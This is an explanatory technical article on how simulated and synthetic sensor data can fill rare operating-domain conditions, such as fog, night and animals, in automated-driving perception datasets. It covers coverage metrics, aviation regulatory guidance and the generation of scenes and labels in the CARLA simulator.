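# Simulated and synthetic data for covering rare operating conditions in perception datasets

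## The operating domain and why real datasets leave parts of it empty

A perception system is the learned component of an automated car, aircraft or robot that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including which objects are present, where the lane runs and which space is free. Engineers train it on recordings in which annotators have marked the objects, then test it on further recordings of the same kind. This works well for conditions that are common in the recordings, such as a dry road by day, but less well for dense fog at night or a deer on a wet road, which the recording vehicles have seldom or never encountered. One way around the shortage is synthetic data, which is sensor data that a computer has wholly or partly calculated by rendering a virtual scene, editing a real recording or running a generative model. Developers use it to train and test perception systems,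 and some want to cite the tests as evidence that a vehicle is safe. Most of the published work concerns road vehicles.

### The operational design domain

Developers design a driving system to work under stated conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), rather than on every road in every weather. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines the ODD of an automated driving system (ADS) as "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function". These conditions may concern the environment, the place, the time of day, the traffic or the road. The British standards body's glossary, *Operational design domain (ODD)* (BSI, 2023), uses almost the same words and credits them to SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation. The European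 Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed several neighbouring definitions but not this one.

Manufacturers set their own ODD, but EU law lists conditions that the system must be able to recognise, including rain, snow, fog, mist, time of day, light intensity and road category. The vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop at the edge of its ODD. The European Commission also counts missed detections, and disturbances such as fog, as safety hazards that can arise without any fault in the system. A detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog is therefore a safety problem in the legal sense.

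ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, provides a standard taxonomy for the content of an ODD. It applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, at which the system drives by itself but only under stated conditions. A level 5 system would have an unlimited ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) summarises the top categories as scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include other road users. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules require manufacturers to describe the weather, lighting and other road users in their ODD, according to law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Animals belong in the ODD too, since one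 annex covers their behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists (session notes in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

In aviation, the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) predates the term. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe an ODD by its parameters, the admissible range of each and, where it matters, how often the values occur. Their example is a learned take-off function that should cover speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. They then suppose that too few recordings exist of take-offs below sea level, and limit the model's domain to altitudes of zero feet and above.

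Shrinking the domain in this way is a good answer to missing data, and a car maker can do the same by excluding dense fog. But the maker still needs some foggy data, because fog can form during a drive, and the vehicle must then recognise it and keep perceiving well enough to stop safely.

Once the ODD has parameters, engineers can divide it into cells, each a combination of values such as fog, night, rural road and pedestrian. A coverage gap is a cell that can occur in the ODD but has too few samples in the dataset, and engineers have formal measures for the extent of such gaps. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) connects this with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, which calls for a dataset to be complete with respect to the input space. The paper's example of an incomplete dataset is one without night images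 for a system that will drive at night. That gap is easy to see and fairly cheap to close, since night images can be collected every day.

### What the sensors measure, and what weather does to it

Fog scatters light out of the path between object and lens and adds a pale veil, so contrast falls with distance. Meteorological visibility is the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5 per cent of its clear-air value. In *FogDrive*, the simulated driving dataset of Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), light fog means a visibility of about 165 metres and dense fog about 50 metres. Rain leaves drops on the lens and makes the road reflect headlamps, and snow hides lane markings. In darkness the signal falls towards the noise level, texture and colour fade, and lamps saturate the pixels around them, as *MetricAnything* (2026) describes.

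Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points with precise distances out to about 100 to 250 metres. It supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. Fog weakens each pulse in both directions, and the droplets reflect light that appears as false points close to the sensor. Rain and snow also scatter the pulses, and *ObsDriveBench* (2026) describes the resulting point clouds as sparse and unstable.

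Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures speed from the shift in their frequency. It captures shapes coarsely, but darkness does not affect it and fog barely does. Panwar and colleagues explain that fog has little effect because its droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, while the waves of a 77-gigahertz car radar are about 4 millimetres long. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites measurements in which fog and rain had negligible effects on radar but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. The effect of heavy rain is less clear because large drops approach the length of the wave. Wet snow can also build up on the sensor's cover.

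Fog interferes with the camera and the lidar at the same time, so a design that relies on one to make up for the other has less redundancy in fog than on a clear day.

### Four scores

Researchers report a perception system's performance as a few scores, given as fractions or percentages. A detection normally counts as correct if the predicted box overlaps the annotated box by more than a fixed fraction.

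- Precision is the share of a system's detections that correspond to a real object.
- Recall is the share of the real objects that the system detects.
- Mean average precision (mAP) takes, for each class of object, the average of precision over all levels of recall, and then the mean over the classes.
- Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is for systems that label every pixel: for each class it divides the pixels that system and annotator both assign to the class by the pixels that at least one of them assigns to it, and then takes the mean over the classes.

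All four measures are averages over whatever the test set contains. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and none in dense fog, and one pedestrian in a thousand in the test set is in dense fog. Overall recall is then 0.8991 instead of 0.9, a drop too small to notice.

### The arithmetic of rarity

How rare is a rare combination? Assume that dense fog fills 0.1 per cent of all recorded frames, that night accounts for 25 per cent, and that an animal stands on the road in 0.1 per cent. These are assumed figures, chosen for round numbers. If the three conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply:

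0.001 × 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00000025

At the assumed rates, an encounter with an animal appears in one frame in 4 million. Recording 4 million frames takes 111 hours at ten frames a second. But if each encounter lasts five seconds, it yields fifty nearly identical frames, so separate encounters come once in 200 million frames, or about 5,600 hours of driving. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) reports that the large public dataset NVIDIA released in 2025 comprises about 1,700 hours. At the assumed rates, the chance that it contains no such encounter is nearly three in four.

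A commercial fleet could drive enough miles to fill even a rare cell with real data. Abbaspour and colleagues estimate that over 9 billion miles of supervised driving had gone into Tesla's data pipeline by early 2026. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that would include about 54,000 encounters with animals on foggy nights. But the fleet must notice an encounter to save it, and a system that fails to detect a deer may have no reason to flag the frame. Each added condition also makes the combination rarer. If the cell also required a lamp shining straight into the lens, and that happened in one frame in a thousand, the 54,000 encounters would fall to 54.

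The conditions are not independent. Fog often forms on clear, calm nights, when the ground cools the air above it, and it lingers past sunrise. If half of the dense-fog frames fall at night instead of a quarter, the cell becomes twice as common, at one frame in 2 million. Deer are most active around dusk and dawn, which also makes the cell more common.

For people and vehicles, the effect is the opposite. Drivers put off journeys in dense fog, pedestrians and cyclists stay in, and recording teams have good reason not to drive, since their safety drivers cannot see far either. Fog also hides objects that are on the road. A pedestrian 80 metres away in fog with 50 metres of visibility is barely visible in the image, and an annotator cannot mark what the image does not show. The figure of one in 4 million is therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, and for a pedestrian instead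 of the animal, the true frequency is probably lower than the product.

The same dependence makes comparisons harder to interpret. Panwar and colleagues write that real fog "arrives entangled with changes in lighting, traffic and scene content". Its density is also uncontrolled, and there is usually no clear recording of the same scene. When a detector scores worse on a foggy set than on a clear one, the difference may come partly from the fog, partly from the time of day and partly from the different mix of road users.

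Planning helps teams cover some parameters but hardly helps with others. Kroth and colleagues compare the domain a dataset should cover with the domain its recordings covered, and rate how easily a team can target each kind of element. Road layout is easy because public maps show cobbles, narrow junctions and tram crossings. They rate weather as middling, since forecasts help but few datasets record more than a general indication of it. Road works and moving objects are hard, and teams have to record them when they happen to encounter them. The combination of fog, night and an animal consists almost entirely of elements a team cannot schedule.

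### How large the real adverse-weather datasets are

Some teams have deliberately collected data in bad weather. The table gives the sizes that Panwar and colleagues list for three widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Weather | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Driving (2018) | 101 images | fog | camera |
| Seeing Through Fog (2020) | about 13,000 frames, from some 10,000 km of driving | fog and snow | cameras, gated near-infrared camera, thermal camera, lidar, radar |
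| ACDC (2021) | 4,006 images, about 1,000 of them in fog | fog, night, rain, snow | camera |

For comparison, the general-purpose Waymo Open dataset has about 230,000 frames. Among the weather datasets, ACDC pairs each image with a clear-weather reference, and Seeing Through Fog has by far the widest range of sensors. None of the three teams could control the fog's density.

These datasets are valuable but small. Dividing a thousand fog images by day and night, four types of road and five classes of object leaves an average of 25 images per combination, and the actual split will be uneven. If a team measures a recall of 0.9 on 100 pedestrians, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.84 to 0.96. Researchers have used Foggy Driving for evaluation and not for training, because its 101 images are too few for much else.

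### Filling the gap, and two uses of what fills it

Engineers have five families of methods for producing the missing frames. They can build a virtual road in a video game engine and compute what the sensors on a virtual car would record. They can write a scenario program that defines a probability distribution over scenes, then sample as many scenes from it as they want. They can also add computed fog, rain, snow or an extra object to a real recording from a clear day. In fog chambers and rain halls, they can expose real sensors to artificial weather made with real water. Finally, they can train a generative model on real images or video and have it produce new ones, for instance from a text description or a sketch of the scene.

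The evidence a team needs for synthetic data depends on how it uses them. If it uses them for training, it can train the system once with the synthetic data and once without, then compare both versions on real test data. If the score rises, the synthetic data helped, however odd they look, and the team does not have to show that the synthetic fog was correct. If the score does not rise, the team discards the data and has lost some computing time.

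Test use means measuring the system on synthetic data, which is informative only if the score helps predict performance on real data. A recall of 0.85 in synthetic fog is useful if recall in real fog is close to 0.85, or at least if the system that does better in synthetic fog also does better in real fog. Researchers call this predictive validity. It can fail because of the domain gap, the difference between synthetic and real data and the change in performance that it causes. Panwar and colleagues, for example, divide their 666 simulated scenes into training, validation and test sets, so a score on the test set measures performance in simulated fog. Errors in the data also do more harm in testing than in training. Synthetic fog that is too thin makes training less effective, but in testing it lets a system pass that cannot cope with real fog.

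When a cell has no real frames, a team cannot directly check synthetic data for it, whether the data is used for training or testing. Without real frames of deer in night fog, a team cannot show that synthetic ones improved detection in that condition. It can show an improvement in nearby cells where it does have real frames, such as fog by day or deer on clear nights, and infer the rest. In training, relying on that inference is a small risk, since added frames seldom do much harm and tests on the nearby cells would probably reveal it. In testing, the score is useful only if the inference holds, and this problem affects the very cells for which the team wanted synthetic data.

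## How coverage of an operating domain is defined and measured

### From conditions to cells

Engineers need a list of the conditions that the data should contain before they can measure coverage gaps. ISO 34503 groups these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery consists of zones, drivable area, junctions, and fixed or temporary structures. The standard describes the drivable area by its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. Environmental conditions are weather, particulates such as fog and dust, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. Developers must then compare their test scenarios with the definition of the operational design domain (ODD) to see how much of it the scenarios cover.

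Kroth and colleagues instead describe datasets with the six-layer model, whose layers are the road network with its signs and markings, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Both schemes need labels on the data. In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) recommend deriving a list of attributes from the ODD and attaching them to every sample. Existing datasets label moving objects well, but they rarely label road works and give at best a rough indication of the weather. Kroth and colleagues therefore look up the weather afterwards from the time and place of the recording. These historical values come from meteorological models, which may miss a fog bank on one stretch of road.

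Suppose a team settles on six parameters for a camera that detects road users.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snowfall |
| Light | day, twilight, night |
| Road | motorway, rural, urban |
| Surface | dry, wet, snow-covered |
| Object | car, pedestrian, cyclist, animal |
| Distance | under 30 m, 30 to 80 m, over 80 m |

The number of cells is the product of the numbers of values:

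4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 1,296

The dataset would need 129,600 labelled objects to put 100 in each cell, even if they were spread evenly, which they never are in real traffic. A seventh parameter with five values would raise the number of cells to 6,480. The list in the table is short compared with ISO's, so a team that works through the whole standard soon has more cells than it could ever fill.

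### Counting combinations

Software testers faced the same growth in combinations long ago, and found that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in conventional programs. They therefore test every combination of two or three settings rather than every combination of all of them. In the example, the six parameters form 15 pairs, which give 166 pairs of values, such as fog with night or night with animal. There are 732 triples of values.

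Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the formal definition. Let Uₜ be the set of all valid combinations of values of any t parameters, and Dₜ the set of those that occur in a dataset D. The t-way coverage of D is

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where the bars mean the number of elements. The word "valid" excludes combinations that cannot occur. If the team rules out rain on a dry road, 165 pairs and 1,188 cells remain.

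One labelled object has a value for each of the six parameters, so it covers 15 pairs. About 20 well-chosen objects are enough to cover all 166 pairs, but they fill at most 20 of the 1,296 cells. They also contain at most 20 of the 48 combinations of weather, light and object, so at least 28 are missing. The case that worried the team, an animal in fog at night, may well be one of them, even though two-way coverage is complete.

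Cody and colleagues also use a measure that compares two datasets with each other instead of with the whole domain. For datasets A and B, set-difference coverage is the share of A's combinations that B lacks:

SDCCₜ(A, B) = |Aₜ ∖ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|

A value of 0 means that B contains every combination in A, and a value of 1 means that B contains none of them. If A is the test set and B the training set, the measure is the share of tested combinations that are absent from the training set.

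Both measures are easy to compute by hand on a toy dataset with three two-valued parameters, which give 8 cells and 12 pairs.

| Frame | Weather | Light | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | clear | day | car |
| Training 2 | clear | night | car |
| Training 3 | fog | day | car |
| Training 4 | clear | day | deer |
| Test 1 | fog | night | car |
| Test 2 | clear | night | deer |

Each individual value occurs in the training set, so one-way coverage is 100 per cent. The training set contains 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so its two-way coverage is 75 per cent. The missing pairs are fog with night, fog with deer and night with deer. The test set contains 6 pairs, and two of them, fog with night and night with deer, do not occur in training, so SDCC₂(test, training) is 2/6, or 33 per cent. Five of the 9 training pairs do not occur in the test set, so SDCC₂(training, test) is 5/9, or 56 per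 cent.

### Whether coverage goes with accuracy

Cody and colleagues tested the connection on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. Each image had four parameters: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region in a map of the data. The researchers made the map with a second network, which learns to compress and restore images, and divided it into 25 squares.

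Accuracy fell from 99 per cent on upright digits to 17 per cent on digits rotated by 90 degrees. Over the same range, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 0 to 28 per cent, and Cody and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with error. A team would normally measure the reverse, the share of pairs in the new images that were missing from training. From 15 degrees onwards, that share varied between 5 and 10 per cent with no trend, while accuracy fell sharply. In initial experiments, the correlation disappeared without the map region, because rotation hardly changes the loop or the darkness of a digit.

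The measure was better at sorting individual images by difficulty. At 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49 per cent of images whose pairs all appeared in the training data, and 18 per cent of those with at least one new pair. A missing pair is therefore a useful sign of difficulty, but full coverage is weak evidence of safety, since the network correctly classified only 21 per cent of fully covered images at 90 degrees.

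A network trained on 12,000 images at three angles and one trained on 9,000 images at a single angle both scored 99 per cent on new images at that single angle. On digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the network with the wider training set scored 85 per cent on covered images, against 75 for the other. However, it had more training images, some of them at 30 degrees, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage. Fine-tuning the upright-digit network only on images with missing pairs did not improve its accuracy, and mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample lowered it. Sampling from the whole map region around the missing pairs improved it. A team that orders synthetic frames for a missing cell should probably order frames from the neighbouring cells as well.

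Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, chose which samples people should label next by looking for combinations of values missing from the labelled data. Their score, coverage density, adds 1/t for each combination of t values that appears in a sample but not in the labelled data, for t from 1 to 6. In tests of several methods on six tabular datasets, picking the samples on which three models disagree came first in seven comparisons, and coverage density multiplied by the model's uncertainty came first in six. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the dataset. None of these experiments used driving images, so for road scenes the link between coverage and accuracy is a reasonable assumption with little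 direct evidence.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of learned components to show that their data are complete and representative. Complete data span the combinations of conditions in the ODD. Representative data follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes, so common conditions are also common in the data.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, trace these properties through EASA's guidance. Objective DA-04 requires applicants to set data-quality requirements for training, validation and test data. DM-07-2, an anticipated means of compliance, calls for sampling according to the prescribed distribution and lists statistical tests for checking that the sample matches it. DM-08 requires the test set to cover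 the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and the anticipated means of compliance for LM-16 include coverage of pairs of parameters. EASA has not specified what level is necessary or which measure a developer should use.

EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tested the idea in their 2023 ForMuLA report, on a network that predicts remaining useful life. They proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each holds enough examples. In practice they did this for two parameters, mission pattern and operating environment, and judged coverage by eye. To check representativeness, they compared the durations of flight phases with bell-shaped target distributions, and noted that the statistical test could reject data that visibly matched the target.

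### The German Aerospace Center's method

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at the German Aerospace Center, describes a procedure for assessing completeness. The procedure works through an ODD as follows.

1. Group related parameters. The type and intensity of precipitation can become one parameter, provided that the merger hides no difference that matters for safety.
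2. Analyse dependencies. Some follow exactly from physics, and others show up only as statistical patterns in data.
3. Write constraints. Exact dependencies remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm. Developers may drop merely improbable combinations only if the authority agrees.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into bins, with finer bins where small differences affect safety.
5. Divide the number of covered cells by the number of required cells. The result must be 1. If it is not, the software lists the missing cells, and engineers turn them into new scenarios, run them and count again.

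Stefani and colleagues demonstrated this on VerticalCAS, a neural network that tells an aircraft to climb or descend when another comes too close. Its inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the time to the closest approach and the previous advice. Dividing all of these inputs into bins yields 55,296,000 cells. The group first left out the previous advice and assumed that the intruder flies level, which cut the number to 192,000. This was by far the largest reduction, and it came from narrowing the question.

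They then applied two constraints. First, they removed altitudes from which an aircraft with a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet a minute could not come within 100 feet of the intruder's level in the time left. With six seconds left, this removes altitude differences of more than 420 feet. Second, they removed every state in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells. The group's earlier simulations, with 1.97 million rows of data, included data in 2,001 of them, or 2.62 per cent.

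Coverage was 3.36 per cent before the constraints. It fell because about two thirds of the covered cells lay in the region that the constraints removed. The earlier simulations therefore matched the dangerous part of the domain badly, though nobody had designed them for coverage.

The group calls the reduction conservative, but the rule about aircraft moving apart is questionable. If the network wrongly tells a descending aircraft to climb through the altitude of an intruder above it, the advice creates a conflict in a state that the tests no longer include.

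A more basic limit for perception is that the network in this case does not use a camera. Its inputs are the same numbers that define a cell, so any two inputs in a cell differ by at most 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet a minute of vertical rate and one second. Two photographs in the cell "fog, night, rural, wet, pedestrian, 30 to 80 metres", by contrast, can differ in every pixel. The method also applies only to parameters that have a numerical scale or at least an order, such as light level, which excludes the type of road and the class of object.

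### Coverage weighted by frequency

Completeness treats all cells alike, which is wrong for some purposes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would experience an accuracy of 90.7 per cent. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial test selection because, without information about frequencies, its results do not estimate performance in use.

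A coverage score can also account for how often conditions occur. Usage-weighted coverage is the total probability of the cells that a dataset covers. The rates assumed earlier were one frame in 1,000 for dense fog, one in four for night and one in 1,000 for an animal. If the three are independent, the four cells covered by the toy training set account for 99.95 per cent of all driving, although half of the cells are empty.

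Either approach gives a priority order for generating synthetic data, but the two orders differ. The table ranks the four empty cells by coverage density, as Katragadda and colleagues define it, and gives each cell's frequency at the assumed rates.

| Empty cell | Missing pairs | Coverage density | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| fog, night, deer | 3 | 1.83 | 1 in 4 million |
| fog, night, car | 1 | 0.83 | about 1 in 4,000 |
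| clear, night, deer | 1 | 0.83 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| fog, day, deer | 1 | 0.83 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

A team that orders its work by missing combinations starts with the deer in night fog, while a team that orders by frequency leaves it until last and might never reach it. Ordering by frequency is right for average accuracy, but for safety the order also has to depend on how much harm a miss would cause, which neither score measures.

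The frequency of a single condition is fairly easy to find, but estimating the frequency of a combination requires a model of how the conditions depend on each other. Wiesbrock proposes describing the operational design domain as an ontology, a structured list of things and their attributes, and attaching probabilities to it. The engineer states how often each value occurs by itself and writes simple functions for dependencies, such as summer being warmer than winter. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution consistent with these inputs. The alternative, a table of conditional probabilities for every parameter, soon grows too large to maintain.

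The worked example is obstacle detection for automatic trains. The same technique could represent the tendency of fog to form at night. A team can compare such a model with a training set cell by cell. If the model predicts 250 frames of fog at night in a million and the dataset has 40, the team orders 210 more. At the assumed rates, it predicts a quarter of a frame with an animal in fog at night, so a purely representative order would include none.

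Completeness and representativeness therefore conflict. Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness, because new data added to repair a distribution also change which combinations are present. But frames added to fill rare cells also distort the distribution. For testing, a team can avoid this conflict by measuring recall separately in each cell and weighting each result by the cell's frequency. This requires enough samples and a reliable frequency estimate for every cell, and rare cells usually have neither.

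The German group's companion study of representativeness shows how far the two properties can diverge. The data on relative altitude reached 89.65 per cent of the bins, yet they bunched within about 500 feet of zero, while the assumed target spread over 2,800 feet on either side. Stefani and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a target distribution P and observed data Q is

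D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

summed over all bins x. It is 0 when the distributions agree. The result was 1.04, where the researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure. Cramér's V, another measure of mismatch, rated the same data "good", so the verdict depends on the formula. It depends on the target as well, and here the researchers had assumed the target from expert knowledge. They rejected the chi-squared test, which EASA names, because with millions of rows it found significant differences even in data that matched almost perfectly.

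### Geometry, density and the network's own features

Some researchers treat each sample as a point in a space whose axes are the ODD's parameters, rather than using cells. Stefani and colleagues review three measures of this kind, which Hirschle and colleagues compared in 2024.

Convex hull coverage is the share of the domain's volume inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the points. Four frames, taken in thick fog and in clear air at both noon and midnight, would cover the entire space of visibility and light, even with no frames in between. Adding a thousand frames inside the hull would not change the score, so using it to choose new data would favor only extreme conditions.

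Another measure is the volume filled by spheres drawn around every point. Points in the middle count towards the score, and the places outside all the spheres are the conditions that still need data. The score depends on the radius of the spheres and can exceed 100 per cent if the radius is large.

Kernel density estimation places a small, smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps together to estimate how densely the data populate the domain. The low-density regions make up the order list. Hirschle and colleagues found that this approach handles large numbers of parameters best. All three measures need a meaningful distance between values, which exists for visibility in metres but not for object types such as cyclist and deer.

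Coverage can also refer to the features that a neural network computes from its input. The German group points out that different scenes may have similar features and similar scenes may have different ones, so full coverage of the ODD does not guarantee even coverage of the features. The map regions in the digit experiment were a simple measure of this kind, since they came from a trained network, and coverage did not track error without them. But a thinly populated region of features has no label showing which conditions to simulate, so someone has to look at its few real frames and guess which fog, lamp or road they have in common before rendering more.

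Other researchers measure coverage by which of a network's internal units the test inputs activate. Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that this coverage did not correlate with the number of misclassified natural inputs. Cody and colleagues present their digit results as a refutation, but they measured coverage of the data rather than the units, so their results only partly answer the criticism.

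Features can at least help with labelling. For *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) had people label short driving scenes by type of conflict, such as a car turning across another's path. They trained a large vision-language model to imitate the labels and used it to annotate more scenes. They then trained a small network to predict those labels from features that the car's perception system had already computed, which takes much less computation than running the large model. This method risks missing rare conditions, because a pedestrian whom the perception system misses in fog may leave hardly any trace in its features, and the scene would then go unlabelled.

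### Where a full score misleads

Under most of these definitions, one sample covers a cell. In the toy dataset, a single synthetic frame of a deer in night fog supplies all three missing pairs and raises two-way coverage from 75 to 100 per cent. But a detector cannot learn to find deer in fog from one frame, and one test frame gives almost no information about recall. Stefani and colleagues accept that a covered cell shows only that somebody tested those conditions, not that the system behaved correctly. Requiring a minimum number of samples per cell helps only if the samples are independent, and successive frames of one deer are not.

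A coverage score reflects only the parameters that someone listed. Suppose a studio fills all 324 animal cells of the larger example with the same computer model of a deer in the same pose. Coverage of those cells is complete, but a real deer that lies down or stands facing the car is still new to the detector. Pose and species are not in the parameter table, so no count based on it can reveal the problem. Synthetic data are especially prone to this because a rendered scene varies only where someone has made it vary, while real recordings also vary in ways that nobody planned.

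Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the description had included one more parameter. A listed parameter can also have the wrong range. In their take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the Mach 0.4 limit, and a developer who overlooked these aircraft would find out only in operation. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything in the real environment.

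*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two types of coverage that de Gelder and colleagues distinguish. One is the share of the ODD that the recordings cover, and the other is the share of the recordings that the list of scenario categories describes. The second is a partial check on whether the list is complete, because if much real driving fits no category, the list is too short. The check works only for conditions that occur in the recordings, so it is weakest for the rare ones that synthetic data are meant to supply.

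Bin width alone can change a coverage score. Suppose a dataset has pedestrians at 10, 40 and 90 metres. Coverage is 100 per cent if distance is divided into three bins that each contain one of these values, but 25 per cent if it is divided into twelve bins of 10 metres. A developer can therefore raise the score without adding data by using fewer bins. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), general safety guidance such as ISO/PAS 8800 requires a well-defined coverage of the domain but leaves the boundaries to specialised standards or expert judgement.

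A wide bin such as "fog" can include very different conditions. In uniform fog, a pedestrian 80 metres away keeps about 23 per cent of the clear-air contrast if visibility is 165 metres, but less than 1 per cent if it is 50 metres. Both frames count as fog, so a team could cover the bin using only the lighter fog.

Wiesbrock uses a uniformity hypothesis to decide when to stop dividing the domain. A cell is small enough when there is reason to believe that the system performs similarly throughout it. Under this rule, "fog" has to be split. But because the cells depend on how a particular detector behaves, a team can check them only with data from inside each cell, and a new version of the detector may need different cells.

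## Scenes built in game engines and by procedural generation

A game engine is software that stores a three-dimensional world as a list of objects and computes what a camera in that world would record. To fill the cell "fog, night, rural, wet, pedestrian, 30 to 80 metres", a team can place a pedestrian 60 metres ahead of a virtual car, lower the sun, turn up the fog and save the image. Many research groups do this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built it on Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine, and describe it in *CARLA* (2017).

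### One frame, from the models to the picture

Building a scene starts with assets, the 3D models of everything that can appear in it. Digital artists made CARLA's assets from scratch at true relative size and kept the geometry simple so that the engine could render it quickly. In 2017 the library had 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians.

CARLA's developers built two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road. They laid out the roads and pavements, placed houses, vegetation and traffic lights by hand, and marked the points where cars and pedestrians can appear. CARLA uses OpenDRIVE, a standard file format for road networks, to describe its roads, according to *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2021). When a scene starts, the simulator gives each pedestrian a random outfit, and sometimes an umbrella or a suitcase, and paints each car at random.

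The user's program then sets the light and weather and positions the camera. To render the frame, the engine splits every model into triangles, projects them onto the image plane and keeps the surface nearest to the camera at each pixel. It calculates that pixel's colour from the surface material, the lamps, the sun and the shadows, and blends in fog according to distance. A game has a few milliseconds to render each frame, so the engine approximates how light travels, especially when it bounces between surfaces.

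The size of the pedestrian in the picture depends on the camera's image width W and horizontal field of view θ. The focal length in pixels is

f = W / (2 tan(θ/2))

and an object of height h at distance d is f × h / d pixels tall. CARLA's *Sensors reference* gives defaults of 800 pixels and 90 degrees, so f is 400 and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 60 metres is 11 pixels tall. A camera with 1,920 pixels across the same angle would show the same person 27 pixels tall. A team that keeps the defaults therefore tests its detector on a harder picture than the car's own camera would supply.

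Finally, the simulator imitates a lens and sensor by adding vignetting, noise, depth-of-field blur, bloom and lens flares. It also adjusts the exposure, which the documentation compares to the adaptation of the eye. The user can adjust the focus, exposure, flares and bloom, but the default values do not describe any particular car camera. The mismatch with a real camera matters most at night, when an approaching headlamp changes the exposure of the whole frame.

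### Labels without annotators

Rendering has an advantage over recording because the engine can generate labels along with each image. The engine keeps a scene graph, a structured list of every object with its type, position and shape, so a program can read out the exact position and bounding box of each car and pedestrian. A simulated depth camera returns the distance to the surface at every pixel, and a simulated segmentation camera returns the object class. These labels take almost no extra work to produce, even for a pedestrian in fog whom a human annotator could not see.

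The class labels still depend on human choices. CARLA Korea's *Sensors reference* documents an older version of the simulator, which assigns each model a class according to the folder that holds it. A model in the wrong folder gets the wrong label in every frame, whereas a human annotator's mistakes would be scattered. The classes can also be unsuitable for a particular dataset. That version puts animals in a class named "Dynamic", along with movable rubbish bins and bags, so a team that wants to label deer has to define a class for them. Its pedestrian class includes people on bicycles, which would merge two of the object types in the earlier table of cells.

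Lane labels have a similar weakness because they come from the road file, not the painted lines. CARLA's documentation warns that its lane sensor reports crossings of lines that are not there when the file and the visible map differ.

The engine also lists objects that the camera cannot see, such as a car behind a house, and a program has to remove them. Panwar and colleagues kept a vehicle only if at least five simulated lidar points hit it within 100 metres, then compared the remaining labels with the segmentation camera's output on 8,096 images. Precision was 95.1 per cent and recall 87.8 per cent. Recall was at least 99 per cent within about 40 metres, so the missing labels mostly belong to distant vehicles that too few points reached. A detector trained on these labels learns to ignore such vehicles, and one that finds them in testing is marked wrong. The segmentation camera takes its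 classes from the same engine, so this check would not reveal a 3D model assigned the wrong class.

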